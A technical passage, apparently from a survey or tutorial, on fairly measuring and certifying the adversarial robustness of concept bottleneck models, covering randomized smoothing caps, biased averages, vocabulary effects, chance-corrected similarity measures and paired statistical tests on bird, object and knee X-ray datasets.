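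The four steps use a simpler formula, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which assumes that one other class receives all the remaining votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this formula certifies no radius when the top class has at most half the votes, whereas the full formula still can. For example, if one bird species has at least 45% of the votes and no other has more than 20%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.036 at $\sigma = 0.1$.

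Zhang and colleagues use the full formula and add the noise to the image generator's latent code, so their radius measures a change in that code, not in the pixels. They draw 1,000 noisy copies per picture and bound the shares of all the classes at once, so they don't need a separate first vote. The overall confidence is 95% per picture, so up to one certificate in 20 could be false.

### Noise that flips concepts

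Gaussian noise doesn't suit a concept that is either present or absent. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) extended smoothing to discrete inputs, where the radius is the number of entries an attacker may change. Zhang and colleagues apply this to the generator's concepts. Each concept flips independently with probability $\rho$, the generator draws the resulting picture, and the classifier's label for that picture counts as one vote.

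Suppose $\rho = 0.1$ and an attacker flips one concept before the noise is added. The noisy copies fall into two groups according to the state of that concept:

| State of the attacked concept | Share of copies before the attack | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% |
| Flipped | 10% | 90% |

The attack changes how common each group is, but not how the classifier votes within a group. In the worst case, the top class has as many of its votes as possible in the group that shrinks. If its share is $p = 0.95$, it wins every copy in the first group and half of those in the second. After the attack, its share is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.55$, which is still a majority. For any $p$ above 0.9, the worst-case share after the attack is

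$$0.1 + 9\,(p - 0.9),$$

which exceeds one half only if $p$ is above 0.944. This threshold assumes that one rival may receive all the other votes. If no rival has more than 2%, a top share of 0.92 is enough, because it can fall only to 0.28 while the rival can rise only to 0.18.

For $d$ adversarial flips, the copies fall into $d+1$ groups according to how many of the attacked concepts the noise flips. The same worst-case argument gives the top share that the certificate needs:

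| Flip probability | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9737 | 0.9986 | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 |
| 0.10 | 0.9444 | 0.9938 | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 |
| 0.20 | 0.8750 | 0.9688 | 0.9922 | 0.9928 | 0.9970 |

More noise lowers the required share, but it also makes that share harder to reach, because the pictures differ more from the original.

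These certificates can understate robustness because they must hold even for the worst classifier with the observed vote share. Lee and colleagues compared their certificates with an exhaustive search on handwritten digits with black-and-white pixels. For one changed pixel, they certified 92.1% of images, while the search showed that 95.4% were robust. For two changed pixels, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%.

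The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues is slightly broader than their proof supports. The theorem covers any concept vector whose thresholded states differ from the original in at most a given number of places, but the proof covers only exact flips, in which a concept's "present" and "absent" values are swapped. The generator works with continuous concept values, which can change without crossing a threshold and still alter the picture.

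### How the sample count caps the radius

Even if every noisy copy votes for the same class, a finite sample can't show that the true share is 1. With $N$ unanimous votes and an error probability of $\beta$, the lower bound on that share is $\beta^{1/N}$. Zhang and colleagues divide their 5% error among two bounds per class, so with ten classes each bound gets 0.25%. With 1,000 unanimous votes, the lower bound is then $0.0025^{1/1000} = 0.9940$.

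In latent space, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9940)$ is about 2.51, so no picture can have a certified radius above $2.51\sigma$. In concept space, the table of required shares shows that 0.9940 can certify at most 1 flip at a flip probability of 0.05, 2 flips at 0.10 and 4 flips at 0.20. A model that never changes its answer would get the same results.

Taking more samples raises these caps slowly. With 100 times as many samples, the latent cap would rise from $2.51\sigma$ to about $3.85\sigma$, and the concept cap at a flip probability of 0.10 would rise from 2 flips to 4.

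Adding classes also lowers the bound a unanimous vote can give, because the same 5% has to cover more bounds. With 15 and 20 classes, that bound is about 0.9936 and 0.9933, respectively. Both are just below the 0.9938 needed for two flips at a flip probability of 0.10, so the largest possible radius falls from two flips to one, even if the model's votes don't change.

### Certified results on birds and everyday objects

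Zhang and colleagues certified the same standard classifier and post-hoc CBM that they had tested for empirical class flips. The table gives average certified radii, measured in L2 distance for latent noise and in number of flips for concept noise.

| Noise | CUB: standard | CUB: CBM | RIVAL-10: standard | RIVAL-10: CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, $\sigma = 0.01$ | 0.0228 | 0.0215 | 0.0246 | 0.0246 |
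| Latent, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 0.0747 | 0.0672 | 0.1232 | 0.1232 |
| Latent, $\sigma = 0.10$ | 0.1034 | 0.0918 | 0.2463 | 0.2463 |
| Latent, $\sigma = 0.30$ | 0.1263 | 0.1183 | 0.7376 | 0.7375 |
| Concepts, $\rho = 0.05$ | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Concepts, $\rho = 0.10$ | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1.834 | 1.822 |
| Concepts, $\rho = 0.20$ | 0.009 | 0.002 | 3.000 | 3.084 |

On birds, the standard classifier has the larger latent radius at every noise level. The concept radii are close to zero for both models. An average concept radius of 0.002 means at most about one picture in 500 is certified against even a single flip, so the differences between the models come from one or two pictures, which is too few to rank the models.

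The certified radii on birds are low because the votes are too divided, not because there are too few samples. Even with 200 classes, a unanimous vote would certify one flip at all three flip probabilities. With 15 concepts and a flip probability of 0.10, only 21% of noisy copies have every concept unchanged. In a separate test with ten concepts, the standard classifier changed its answer on 34% of noisy copies at this flip probability. A one-flip certificate allows changed answers on about 6% of copies if they all go to one rival class.

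A low certified radius is also not necessarily a fault here, because a flip in the generator may change the species.

#### Radii at the cap

On the original RIVAL-10 task, the latent radii up to $\sigma = 0.10$ are 2.46 times the noise level for both models and every subset of pictures, which indicates that they are at their cap. The one-flip average at a flip probability of 0.05 is also exactly at its cap. These results show that both models are very stable on this task, but not which is more robust.

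At a flip probability of 0.10, a picture gets a radius of 2 only if all 1,000 votes agree. If the other pictures all have a radius of 1, the averages imply that the votes were unanimous on about 83% of pictures for the standard classifier and 82% for the CBM. The difference is two or three pictures in a subset of 200.

The two halves of the table evidently use different confidence levels. The latent cap is $2.46\sigma$, which matches an error probability of 0.1% per bound, whereas the stated settings imply 0.25% and a cap of $2.51\sigma$. The concept results can't have used 0.1%, because that would lower the bound for a unanimous vote to 0.9931, too low to certify two flips at a flip probability of 0.10. The average number of certified flips could then be at most 1, and the average in the table is higher.

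At $\sigma = 0.10$, the standard classifier has a latent radius of 0.2463 with the original 18 concepts and 0.2513 with 27 or 36. Both figures are caps, and they differ only because of the confidence level, so the increase is not evidence that a larger vocabulary improves robustness. To help readers compare tables, an evaluator can print the cap beside each average, along with the share of images that reach it.

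#### Harder versions of RIVAL-10

Zhang and colleagues also added ten classes to RIVAL-10, chosen to be either similar to the original ones or dissimilar. At a flip probability of 0.10, the cap is now one flip, so the average radius is just the share of correct, non-abstaining predictions with a one-flip certificate. Multiplying it by smoothed accuracy gives the share of all pictures that are both correct and certified:

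| Classes added | Standard | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Ten similar | 74% | 85% |
| Ten dissimilar | 96% | 90% |

Here the certificates do distinguish the models, and the better model depends on the task. The original ten-class averages of about 1.83 can't be a baseline for these results because they were capped at 2.

### Averages that leave out failures

Zhang and colleagues average the radius only over pictures that the smoothed model classifies correctly without abstaining. As the noise increases, the difficult pictures drop out of the average, leaving an easier set.

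On birds, raising $\sigma$ from 0.10 to 0.30 increases the standard classifier's average latent radius from 0.103 to 0.126 when errors and abstentions are excluded. But its smoothed accuracy, which counts abstentions as errors, falls from 81.7% to 62.4%. If each error or abstention counts as a radius of zero, the average radius falls from 0.084 to 0.079. The CBM's average radius also rises when these failures are excluded and falls when they count as zero.

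The effect is stronger in their test with ten generator concepts, which compares a standard classifier with PixPNet, a prototype network. These are the standard classifier's results on 400 pictures:

| Flip probability | Smoothed accuracy | Average radius | Correct and certified for one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.0125 | 1.25% (5 pictures) |
| 0.10 | 75.25% | 0.0133 | 1.00% (4 pictures) |
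| 0.20 | 28.75% | 0.0609 | 1.50% (6 pictures) |
| 0.30 | 12.50% | 0.2200 | 1.75% (7 pictures) |

The average radius rises almost eighteenfold, while the number of certified pictures increases from five to seven. Most of the rise comes from averaging over 50 pictures instead of 400.

The last column is the certified accuracy at a radius of one flip. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of all test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. The denominator includes images that the model misclassifies or abstains on. Plotting certified accuracy against $r$ shows whether a model certifies many images at small radii or a few at large radii, which an average would not show.

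Counting failures as zero doesn't fully fix the average, as Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. Their example compares two classifiers on two equally common classes, with $\sigma = 1$. One gives the same answer for every input, so it is right half the time. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

| Noisy copies per image | Always the same answer | Right on 90% of copies |
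|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

As the sample grows, the useless classifier first scores higher than the other classifier, then lower, then higher again. With 200 copies, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is 50% for the useless classifier and 100% for the other.

The average radius favours images that are already easy. Raising the top class's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues exploited this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, by discarding difficult images during training and concentrating on easy ones. At $\sigma = 0.5$, their average radius was 0.760, compared with 0.562 for ordinary training on noisy images, but their accuracy at radius zero was 59.3%, compared with 68.7%. When sample counts differ between studies, they recommend reporting the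 distribution of the top class's vote share, estimated from a large sample.

### Certificates for the concepts themselves

All the certificates above protect only the class chosen by the smoothed model. They don't cover the original classifier, which predicts without a vote, and every concept shown to the user can still change. Smoothing can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on generated pictures of birds, it raised the CBM's accuracy under the stronger concept attack from 41% to 55.5%, but lowered its accuracy on unattacked pictures from 100% to 82.5%.

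Other certificates for models with concepts have the same limit. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) defends CBMs against backdoors whose trigger is a pattern of concept values. It divides the concepts into groups and combines classifiers in an ensemble, which guarantees the predicted class as long as the trigger contains at most a certain number of concepts. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) verify the robustness of whole systems in which a network extracts symbols from an input and a second component reasons from them to an answer, much as a CBM's head does. They prove that exact verification is intractable in general, so they use an approximation that can fail to certify some robust cases.

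#### One certificate per concept

Randomized smoothing can protect concepts if the majority vote is taken separately for each one. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) notes that a classifier with several outputs can be treated as several independent classifiers, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general procedure for any function that returns 0 or 1. For a CBM, the evaluator would add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to copies of the image, threshold each copy's concept scores, and take the majority result for each concept. If $p_k$ is the lower bound on the share of copies that agree with the majority for concept $k$, the certified radius for that concept is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_k)$.

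Here are invented bounds for the five-concept model, with $\sigma = 0.25$ on pixels from 0 to 1:

| Concept | Majority state | Lower bound on its share | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | Active | 0.95 | 0.411 |
| Curved beak | Inactive | 0.90 | 0.320 |
| Long tail | Active | 0.85 | 0.259 |
| White belly | Inactive | 0.60 | 0.063 |
| Red crown | Inactive | 0.99 | 0.582 |

No change to the image with an L2 norm of up to 0.25 can flip any concept except "white belly". If the head takes the voted concepts as zeros and ones, this also certifies the class as A, which scores 3 whether or not "white belly" flips. B scores 1, and C scores 0, or 1 if "white belly" flips.

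The same noisy copies can be used for every concept, but the permitted error has to be divided among the concepts' bounds. With 1,000 copies and 95% confidence, dividing it among 112 concepts lowers the cap on the certified radius only slightly, from $2.75\sigma$ to $2.42\sigma$, provided that a separate set of copies is used to determine each majority state.

A majority vote makes no sense for continuous concepts, such as those on the knee X-rays. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes a regression version of smoothing that guarantees a similar output value instead of an identical label.

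#### Certifying several concepts together

Separate certificates, like erasure attacks on one concept at a time, can overstate the damage a single perturbation can do. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) accounts for this in classifiers that assign several labels to an image. The base classifier predicts a fixed number of labels for each noisy copy of the image, and the smoothed classifier returns the $k$ labels predicted most often. *MultiGuard* certifies that at least $e$ of the image's true labels are among the $k$ returned under any perturbation up to a given L2 size.

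They turn $e$ into two scores. Certified precision is $e/k$, and certified recall is $e$ divided by the number of true labels. On a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, they compared the joint certificate with separate ones for each label, at an L2 radius of 0.5:

| Certificate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each label | 24.3% | 51.6% |
| Joint | 31.3% | 66.4% |

They also tested the method on NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs labelled with 81 visual concepts. None of their models is a CBM, but the certificate works with any classifier that returns a set of labels. A concept layer can return such a set by listing its highest-scoring concepts. The theorem also allows any reference set in place of the true labels. If an evaluator uses the $k$ concepts that the smoothed model lists for the clean image as the reference set, $e/k$ is a guaranteed minimum for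 the top-$k$ overlap.

The main obstacle is that $k$ is fixed, whereas the number of active concepts varies from image to image. If a bird has ten active concepts and $k$ is 15, the list will include at least five inactive ones. The certificate can guarantee that active concepts stay on the list, but an attacker may still be able to change which inactive ones appear with them. Where listing an inactive concept could do harm, as with the bone spur on the knee X-ray, the separate certificates are more useful because they also cover concepts that should stay inactive.

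## Comparing models fairly

Besides the models themselves, the test images, vocabulary, task and attack can all contribute to a gap between two robustness figures. An evaluator can keep some of these other factors the same for every model, and must report the rest so that readers can judge how much of the gap they explain.

### Testing on the same images

Sinha and colleagues filter their test images separately for each model. They skip an image if the model misclassifies it or gets 60% or fewer of its yes-or-no concepts right. For the knee X-rays, they skip an image if the root-mean-square error of the model's concept predictions is 0.6 or more. They therefore attack two models on different images if the models make different mistakes.

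Measuring erasure only on the images a model classifies correctly tends to make the weaker model look more robust. Suppose a test set has 60 easy images and 40 hard ones, and an attack erases 20% of the concepts on easy images and 80% on hard ones, whichever model it attacks. A model that classifies all 100 images correctly has an erasure rate of 44%. A model that classifies all the easy images but only ten of the hard ones correctly has a rate of 29%, even though it is no more robust on the images both models get right, because its average excludes the other 30 hard images.

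This effect can't explain the main result of Sinha and colleagues on birds, where the attack erased 66% of the joint model's concepts and 23% of the defended hybrid's. The models' clean class errors are 0.19 and 0.28, so the joint model keeps about 81% of the images and the hybrid about 72%. Even if the joint model kept every image the hybrid did, and lost every concept on the images that only it kept, its erasure rate on the shared images would still be about 62%. A shift of a few points could matter for the smaller differences between undefended models.

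The concept condition removes very different numbers of images on different datasets. With 112 bird concepts, a model that predicts that every concept is absent meets the condition on any photograph with 44 or fewer concepts present. On the knee X-rays, the models' average errors of 0.53 to 0.58 are close to the limit of 0.6, so the condition probably removes a sizeable share of the images.

Zhang and colleagues use one set for both models, keeping only generated pictures on which the two agree, although this favours easy pictures. The set also depends on which models are compared. When they add PixPNet, the prototype network, they build a new set of 400 pictures on which it agrees with the standard classifier. One of their tables lists all three models, but the columns for the standard classifier and the CBM repeat the earlier results. PixPNet's smoothed accuracy in one row is 88.9%, which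 is impossible with 400 pictures, so it is unclear which pictures its column describes.

If the photographs are labelled, an evaluator can report robustness on two sets of images. The first contains only the images that every model classifies correctly without an attack, and the evaluator reports how many there are. The second is the whole test set, where an image misclassified without an attack counts as a failure. If the models rank differently on the two sets, the ranking depends on the images that at least one model misclassifies without an attack.

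### Reporting clean errors beside robustness

A concept layer that gives the same output for every image has no flips under any attack. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* reports an example. Its robust model treats any description within $r$ errors of a class as belonging to that class. The task uses five digits, so at $r = 5$ every description belongs to every class and the model ignores the image. Its output doesn't change under attack, so its stability score is perfect, but its accuracy is 29.9% with or without the attack. For $r$ from 0 to 4, clean accuracy was almost perfect.

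Less extreme cases are harder to spot. These are the clean errors of the models that Sinha and colleagues attacked:

| Model | Birds: class | Birds: concepts | Knee: grade | Knee: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Sequential | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Hybrid | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Defended joint | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Defended hybrid | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

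The errors with and without the defence are similar for digits but not for birds, although the appendix describes them as similar for both. Of the 112 bird concepts, the defended hybrid gets about 20 wrong on a typical photograph without an attack, compared with about 15 for the joint model and 8 for the sequential one. A user who rarely faces an attacker might reasonably prefer the sequential model, even though the attack erases 56% of its concepts.

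If 20 of the 112 concepts were present on a typical bird, a model that always answered "absent" would also have an error of 0.18. The useful reference is the error from always giving the best constant answer for each concept, which is the more common state for a binary concept and the average for a continuous one.

Comparing concept error with the error of always predicting the average matters most for the knee figures. The defended hybrid has the lowest concept error in its column, 0.53, and the confounding attack moved its concepts by an average of only 0.0019. If 0.53 is well below the error of always predicting the average, the concept layer is responding to the X-rays and its stability is evidence of robustness. If the two errors are close, the layer may be stable only because it hardly responds to the X-rays.

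A second check, which needs no labels, is to compare the concept lists of many random pairs of clean images and report the average number of differences beside the number of flips under attack. A layer with two flips under attack is stable in a useful way if clean images differ by 30 concepts on average, but its output is nearly constant if they differ by only three.

Some robustness scores leave out the concept layer. As written, Sridhar's formulas measure the distance to a class boundary from the annotated concept vector, not the predicted one. A concept layer could get much worse without changing this score, so it is especially important to read the score alongside clean accuracy, which fell from 72.2% to 46.0% as the defence grew stronger.

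### Allowing for vocabulary size

If each concept flips independently on 5% of images, a model with 15 concepts keeps all of them unchanged on 46% of images, and a model with 112 concepts does so on 0.3%.

The flip rate per concept removes this effect. But for some applications the share of images with no flips is the figure that matters, and there is a way to compare it across vocabularies. The evaluator repeatedly draws a random subset of the larger vocabulary, equal in size to the smaller one, and counts the images on which nothing in the subset flips. If $f$ of $K$ concepts flip on an image, the chance that a random subset of $n$ concepts contains none of them is

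$$\binom{K-f}{n} \Big/ \binom{K}{n}.$$

If an attack flips five of 112 concepts, a random subset of 15 is unchanged 48% of the time. This holds even if the flips are not independent, and they often aren't, since an attack on one concept can spread to others. However, the calculation treats all concepts as interchangeable. If the smaller vocabulary consists of the 15 most common concepts, as in Zhang and colleagues' bird experiments, the comparison would be fairer with a subset of similarly common concepts.

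### Allowing for the number of active concepts

Two unrelated concept lists still overlap by chance, and longer lists overlap more. If a share $p$ of the concepts is active in each list and the lists are independent, a share $p^2$ is active in both and $2p - p^2$ in at least one. The Jaccard similarity to expect by chance is therefore about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

This value is 0.05 when a tenth of the concepts are active and 0.33 when half are. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) uses the same approximation, a ratio of two expected values, as a random baseline for comparing sets of parameters in language models. The approximation is accurate for large sets.

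The baseline matters for interpreting the bird results of Sinha and colleagues, where the joint model's similarity under the confounding attack was 0.20. If a third of the model's concepts are active, two unrelated lists would have the same similarity. If only a tenth are active, the attacked list still resembles the original much more than chance would predict.

Researchers who study feature selection, where an algorithm picks the most useful input variables, met this problem earlier. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) calls a measure corrected for chance if its expected value under random selection doesn't depend on how many features are chosen. Kuncheva's index has this property. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists it with Jaccard as the two most widely accepted measures.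 For two lists of $k$ concepts each that share $o$ of them, it is

$$\frac{oK - k^2}{k(K-k)}.$$

The index is 1 when two lists of active concepts are identical and 0 when they overlap as much as expected by chance. For example, suppose two models have 100 concepts each, with 10 active in the first and 50 in the second. If an attack replaces half of the active concepts with others, five survive in the first model and 25 in the second. The Jaccard similarity is 0.33 for both, but the index is 0.44 for the first model and 0 for the second, because two random lists of 50 out of 100 concepts also share 25 on average.

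Attacks often change the length of the list, and the index assumes equal lengths. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, covers the general case. For lists of $a$ and $b$ concepts it is

$$\frac{2(oK - ab)}{a(K-b) + b(K-a)},$$

which equals Kuncheva's index when $a = b$. In the five-concept model, both lists have two concepts and share one, so kappa is $1/6$, or 0.17, compared with a Jaccard similarity of 0.33.

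These corrections assume that every concept is equally likely to appear. In practice, some concepts are active on nearly every bird, so the lists of two unrelated photographs overlap more than the formula predicts. The average similarity between different clean images is a better baseline, and it can be computed from the random pairs already used in the previous check. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods* (2019) provides significance tests for whether a single attacked list resembles the original more than expected by chance. Ecologists and biologists use these tests on records of presence and absence.

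#### Matching the number of active concepts

Another approach is to give both models equally long lists of active concepts. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) do this in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* when they compare their model, HypCBM, with a label-free CBM. HypCBM places images and concepts in a curved space where each concept has a cone, wide for general concepts and narrow for specific ones. An image activates a concept if it falls inside that concept's cone; otherwise the concept's score is exactly zero. The label-free model gives every concept a continuous score, so Uyterlinde et al. choose a threshold that makes its average number of active concepts equal to HypCBM's.

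They then compare the lists for clean and corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 images, using 15 types of corruption. At the mildest severity, HypCBM's Jaccard similarity is on average about 0.3 higher than the label-free model's, which falls as low as 0.3 under noise. At the highest severity, HypCBM's similarity is still above 0.7. HypCBM also classifies more accurately than the label-free model under 13 of the 15 corruptions.

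Matching the averages gives both models roughly the same chance similarity, which removes an obvious source of bias. Several others could remain:

- A fixed threshold matches the lists only as long as the scores keep their overall level. If noise lowers all of the label-free model's scores slightly, its list can empty out even though the ranking stays the same. Taking the same number of top concepts from each image would show whether this happened.
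- The label-free model's head doesn't normally use such a list. When Uyterlinde and colleagues kept only its highest scores, its accuracy with five concepts fell from 39.7% to 25.0%. They take this as evidence that sparsity alone doesn't explain HypCBM's accuracy. It also means that the short list omits scores which the label-free model relies on.
- The two models apparently use different image networks, trained on the same 20 million images but with different objectives. In a separate test of whether a concept such as "school" appears together with its parent "building", the label-free model scored 0.63 with its usual network and 0.44 with HypCBM's. HypCBM scored 0.84. There is no such control for the stability test.

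The most useful missing figure is the similarity between HypCBM's lists for different clean images. A value above 0.7 under the harshest corruption is impressive if two unrelated photographs score 0.1, but much less so if they score 0.6 because the same general concepts are active everywhere. Uyterlinde and colleagues remove roughly the most general fifth of the concepts, which makes the second case less likely. Like other corruption tests, this one does not measure resistance to an attacker.

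### Matching the budget and the attack effort

Every model should be tested with the same perturbation budget, in the same norm and on the same pixel scale. The numbers of steps and restarts can differ, as long as the attack's success rate against each model has levelled off. The attacked images should be generated separately for each model, because images made to fool one model put it at a disadvantage when they are also used to test another.

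An evaluator should also confirm that the attack lowers accuracy on the attributes it targets. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* compares four concept-based models under the same three attacks, each of which tries to make the model misread chosen attributes, and reports that accuracy on the attacked attribute fell to nearly 0% at large budgets. Without this check, an evaluator could mistake a failed attack for robustness when a model keeps its class accuracy.

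Two of the four models in that paper are unusually easy to compare fairly because they share a trained attribute recogniser and a probability model linking attributes to classes, and differ only in how they combine the two. When the attack targeted one of five digits with an L-infinity budget of 0.11, the ordinary version's accuracy fell below 40%, while the robust version's stayed above 80%. This gap must come from how they combine the outputs. The ordinary CBM has its own recogniser, so its lower accuracy is weaker evidence against linear heads. All the attacks targeted attributes, and attacking each model's final class instead could narrow the gaps.

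### Matching the task

The name of the dataset doesn't identify the task. Sridhar's results on CUB cover 15 of its 200 species. A clean accuracy of 72.2% on 15 species is a much weaker result than the 80.1% that the joint model of Koh and colleagues reached on all 200, and robustness figures from the two tasks aren't comparable either. (Sridhar's concept layer also ends in a sigmoid, which rules out unbounded scores as the explanation for distances too large to be possible.)

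#### Similar and dissimilar classes

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the classes directly by adding five or ten ImageNet classes to the ten in RIVAL-10, while keeping the same 18 concepts. A language model helped them pick classes that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ten. They used two image networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, each as a standard classifier and as a CBM. The table shows how often the predicted class changed under random latent noise with a limit of 0.3.

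| Classes added | ResNet-50: standard | ResNet-50: CBM | DenseNet-161: standard | DenseNet-161: CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Ten dissimilar | 0.47% | 0.61% | 0.12% | 0.29% |
| Ten similar | 8.01% | 6.10% | 6.68% | 9.95% |

Adding similar classes raises the flip rate more than tenfold for every model tested. The number of classes matters less. With ResNet-50, the flip rate was 10.06% with five similar classes and 6.94% with ten. A robustness figure for a CBM is therefore of little use unless another model has been tested on the same classes.

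The last row also shows that the ranking depends on the network. The CBM changes its answer less often than the standard classifier with ResNet-50, but more often with DenseNet-161. At least for random noise, the DenseNet results contradict Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that bottlenecks are especially helpful when classes are similar. Neither ranking is secure, however, because the gaps of about two and three points are not large compared with the variation between subsets of pictures.

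Whether the standard DenseNet is more robust on similar or dissimilar classes depends on how many of the 18 concepts flip. With five flips, it changes its answer on 9.5% of pictures when the ten classes are similar and on 5.3% when they are dissimilar. With ten flips, the figures are 14.1% and 35.5%. Testing a single perturbation size would therefore have given a misleading picture of either task.

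#### Eighteen, 27 and 36 concepts

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the ten original RIVAL-10 classes and enlarged the vocabulary with concepts that a language model proposed. They again used ResNet-50. These are the shares of pictures whose predicted class changed:

| Vocabulary | 5 flips: standard | 5 flips: CBM | 10 flips: standard | 10 flips: CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 concepts | 0.75% | 0.77% | 5.79% | 5.74% |
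| 27 concepts | 1.42% | 1.44% | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 concepts | 0.29% | 0.36% | 2.65% | 3.11% |

Whether the largest vocabulary looks more or less robust than the smallest depends on whether we flip the same number of concepts in each or the same percentage. Ten flips change the CBM's class on 5.74% of pictures with 18 concepts and on 3.11% with 36, so the larger vocabulary looks more robust. But ten flips are 56% of the smaller vocabulary and only 28% of the larger. Flipping 28% of the smaller vocabulary, which is five concepts, changes the class on just 0.77% of pictures, so at equal percentages the larger vocabulary looks about four times worse. Neither comparison is correct in general. Matching the number of flips suits an attacker limited to a certain number of edits, while matching the percentage suits a fault that affects every concept with the same probability.

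The standard classifier has no concept layer, but its flip rates also rise and fall with the vocabulary, so most of the variation between rows can't come from the CBM's bottleneck. The differences between the two models are small, and at 27 concepts the CBM's 0.13-point advantage is well within the variation of about 0.9 points between subsets. That gap is too small to need an explanation, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the 27 concepts are redundant and so absorb the flips.

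### Testing differences image by image

For the main comparison on birds, Zhang and colleagues draw five random subsets of 200 pictures and compute both models' flip rates on each. They apply a paired t-test to the five differences between the models' rates. They do this for each of five noise limits and each of four numbers of flips, for a total of nine tests.

Taken alone, all nine differences have p-values below 0.05. But with nine tests, the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 by luck is higher than 5%, so they apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction:

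1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by 9, the next by 8, and so on.
3. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, raise it to match.

The smallest p-value, for five imposed flips, becomes 0.032. The next becomes 0.073, and the remaining seven fall between 0.086 and 0.098. Only the difference at five flips remains significant. The CBM changed its answer more often in all nine tests, so the other eight results don't show that the models are equal. The nine tests aren't separate confirmations, because they all use the same pictures and the same two models.

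A bigger problem is that the five subsets may overlap, as Zhang and colleagues note, because they all come from one pool. Two subsets of 200 pictures share 100 on average if the pool contains 400, and 40 if it contains 1,000. The t-test treats the five differences between the models as independent, but overlap makes them look more consistent than differences from five fresh samples would. If the pool contained only 200 pictures, all five subsets would be identical, and even a chance difference would look almost certain to be real. Drawing 50 subsets instead of five would also shrink the p-values without adding any new pictures.

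The remedy is to treat the image as the unit. For the final class, McNemar's test uses only the images on which exactly one of the two models is right. Suppose two models have accuracies under attack of 54% and 50% on the same 1,000 images. The strength of the evidence depends on how often they disagree:

| Only the first is right | Only the second is right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | Below 0.0001 |
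| 300 | 260 | About 0.09 |

Both rows have the same two accuracies, so a reader who sees only the percentages can't tell them apart.

For concept measures, the evaluator subtracts one model's value from the other's on each image and averages the differences. To get a bootstrap confidence interval, the evaluator resamples the images with replacement, recomputes the average, and repeats this a few thousand times. Each resampled image should keep all its concepts, because flips within an image tend to occur together. 500 images with 112 concepts each therefore provide far fewer than 56,000 independent observations. The pairing works even if the models have different vocabularies, provided that the measure is comparable.

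These tests account for the choice of images, but they don't show whether the same training method would give the same result again. The spreads that Zhang and colleagues report come from different subsets of images, so they apply only to the models tested. Sinha and colleagues average over three random seeds, which is better evidence about a training method, though three is few. Showing that one method is more robust than another requires training several models of each kind and pairing the images within each comparison.

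### Comparing a CBM with other kinds of model

A standard classifier has no named concepts, and a prototype network has stored image parts instead. Their internal layers can't be compared with a CBM's, but their answers can. Because Zhang and colleagues make their changes inside the image generator, every model receives the same pictures, and the size of the perturbation doesn't depend on the model. These are the results for the standard classifier and PixPNet on birds:

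| Perturbation | Standard | PixPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| Latent noise, $\sigma = 0.10$ | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| Each concept flips with probability 0.10 | 34.0% | 36.6% |
| Each concept flips with probability 0.20 | 54.3% | 57.4% |

PixPNet changes its answer more often than the standard classifier in every row. With randomized smoothing, the ranking depends on the measure. PixPNet has slightly higher smoothed accuracy at both noise levels, but its average certified radius is smaller, at 0.055 against 0.075 for the lower noise level.

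Models can be compared fairly only if the perturbations come from the same generator setup. The PixPNet tests use ten generator concepts, while the earlier CBM tests use 15. At a flip probability of 0.10, the standard classifier's smoothed accuracy is 75.25% with ten concepts and 95.1% with 15, even though fewer concepts flip on average when there are ten. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results, so they can't be combined to rank PixPNet against the CBM.

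This method doesn't replace pixel attacks on real photographs, and it doesn't measure changes in the explanations. PixPNet might give the same answer while matching the bird to completely different stored parts, and a CBM can give the same answer with a false list of concepts. An evaluator can measure each kind of change separately, for example as the share of images on which the top prototype or the top concept changes. Dividing each share by how often the top prototype or concept differs between two unrelated clean images puts the two measures on a rough common scale. But a changed prototype and a changed concept may mislead users to different degrees, and only a user study could compare those effects.

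### What each measure can compare

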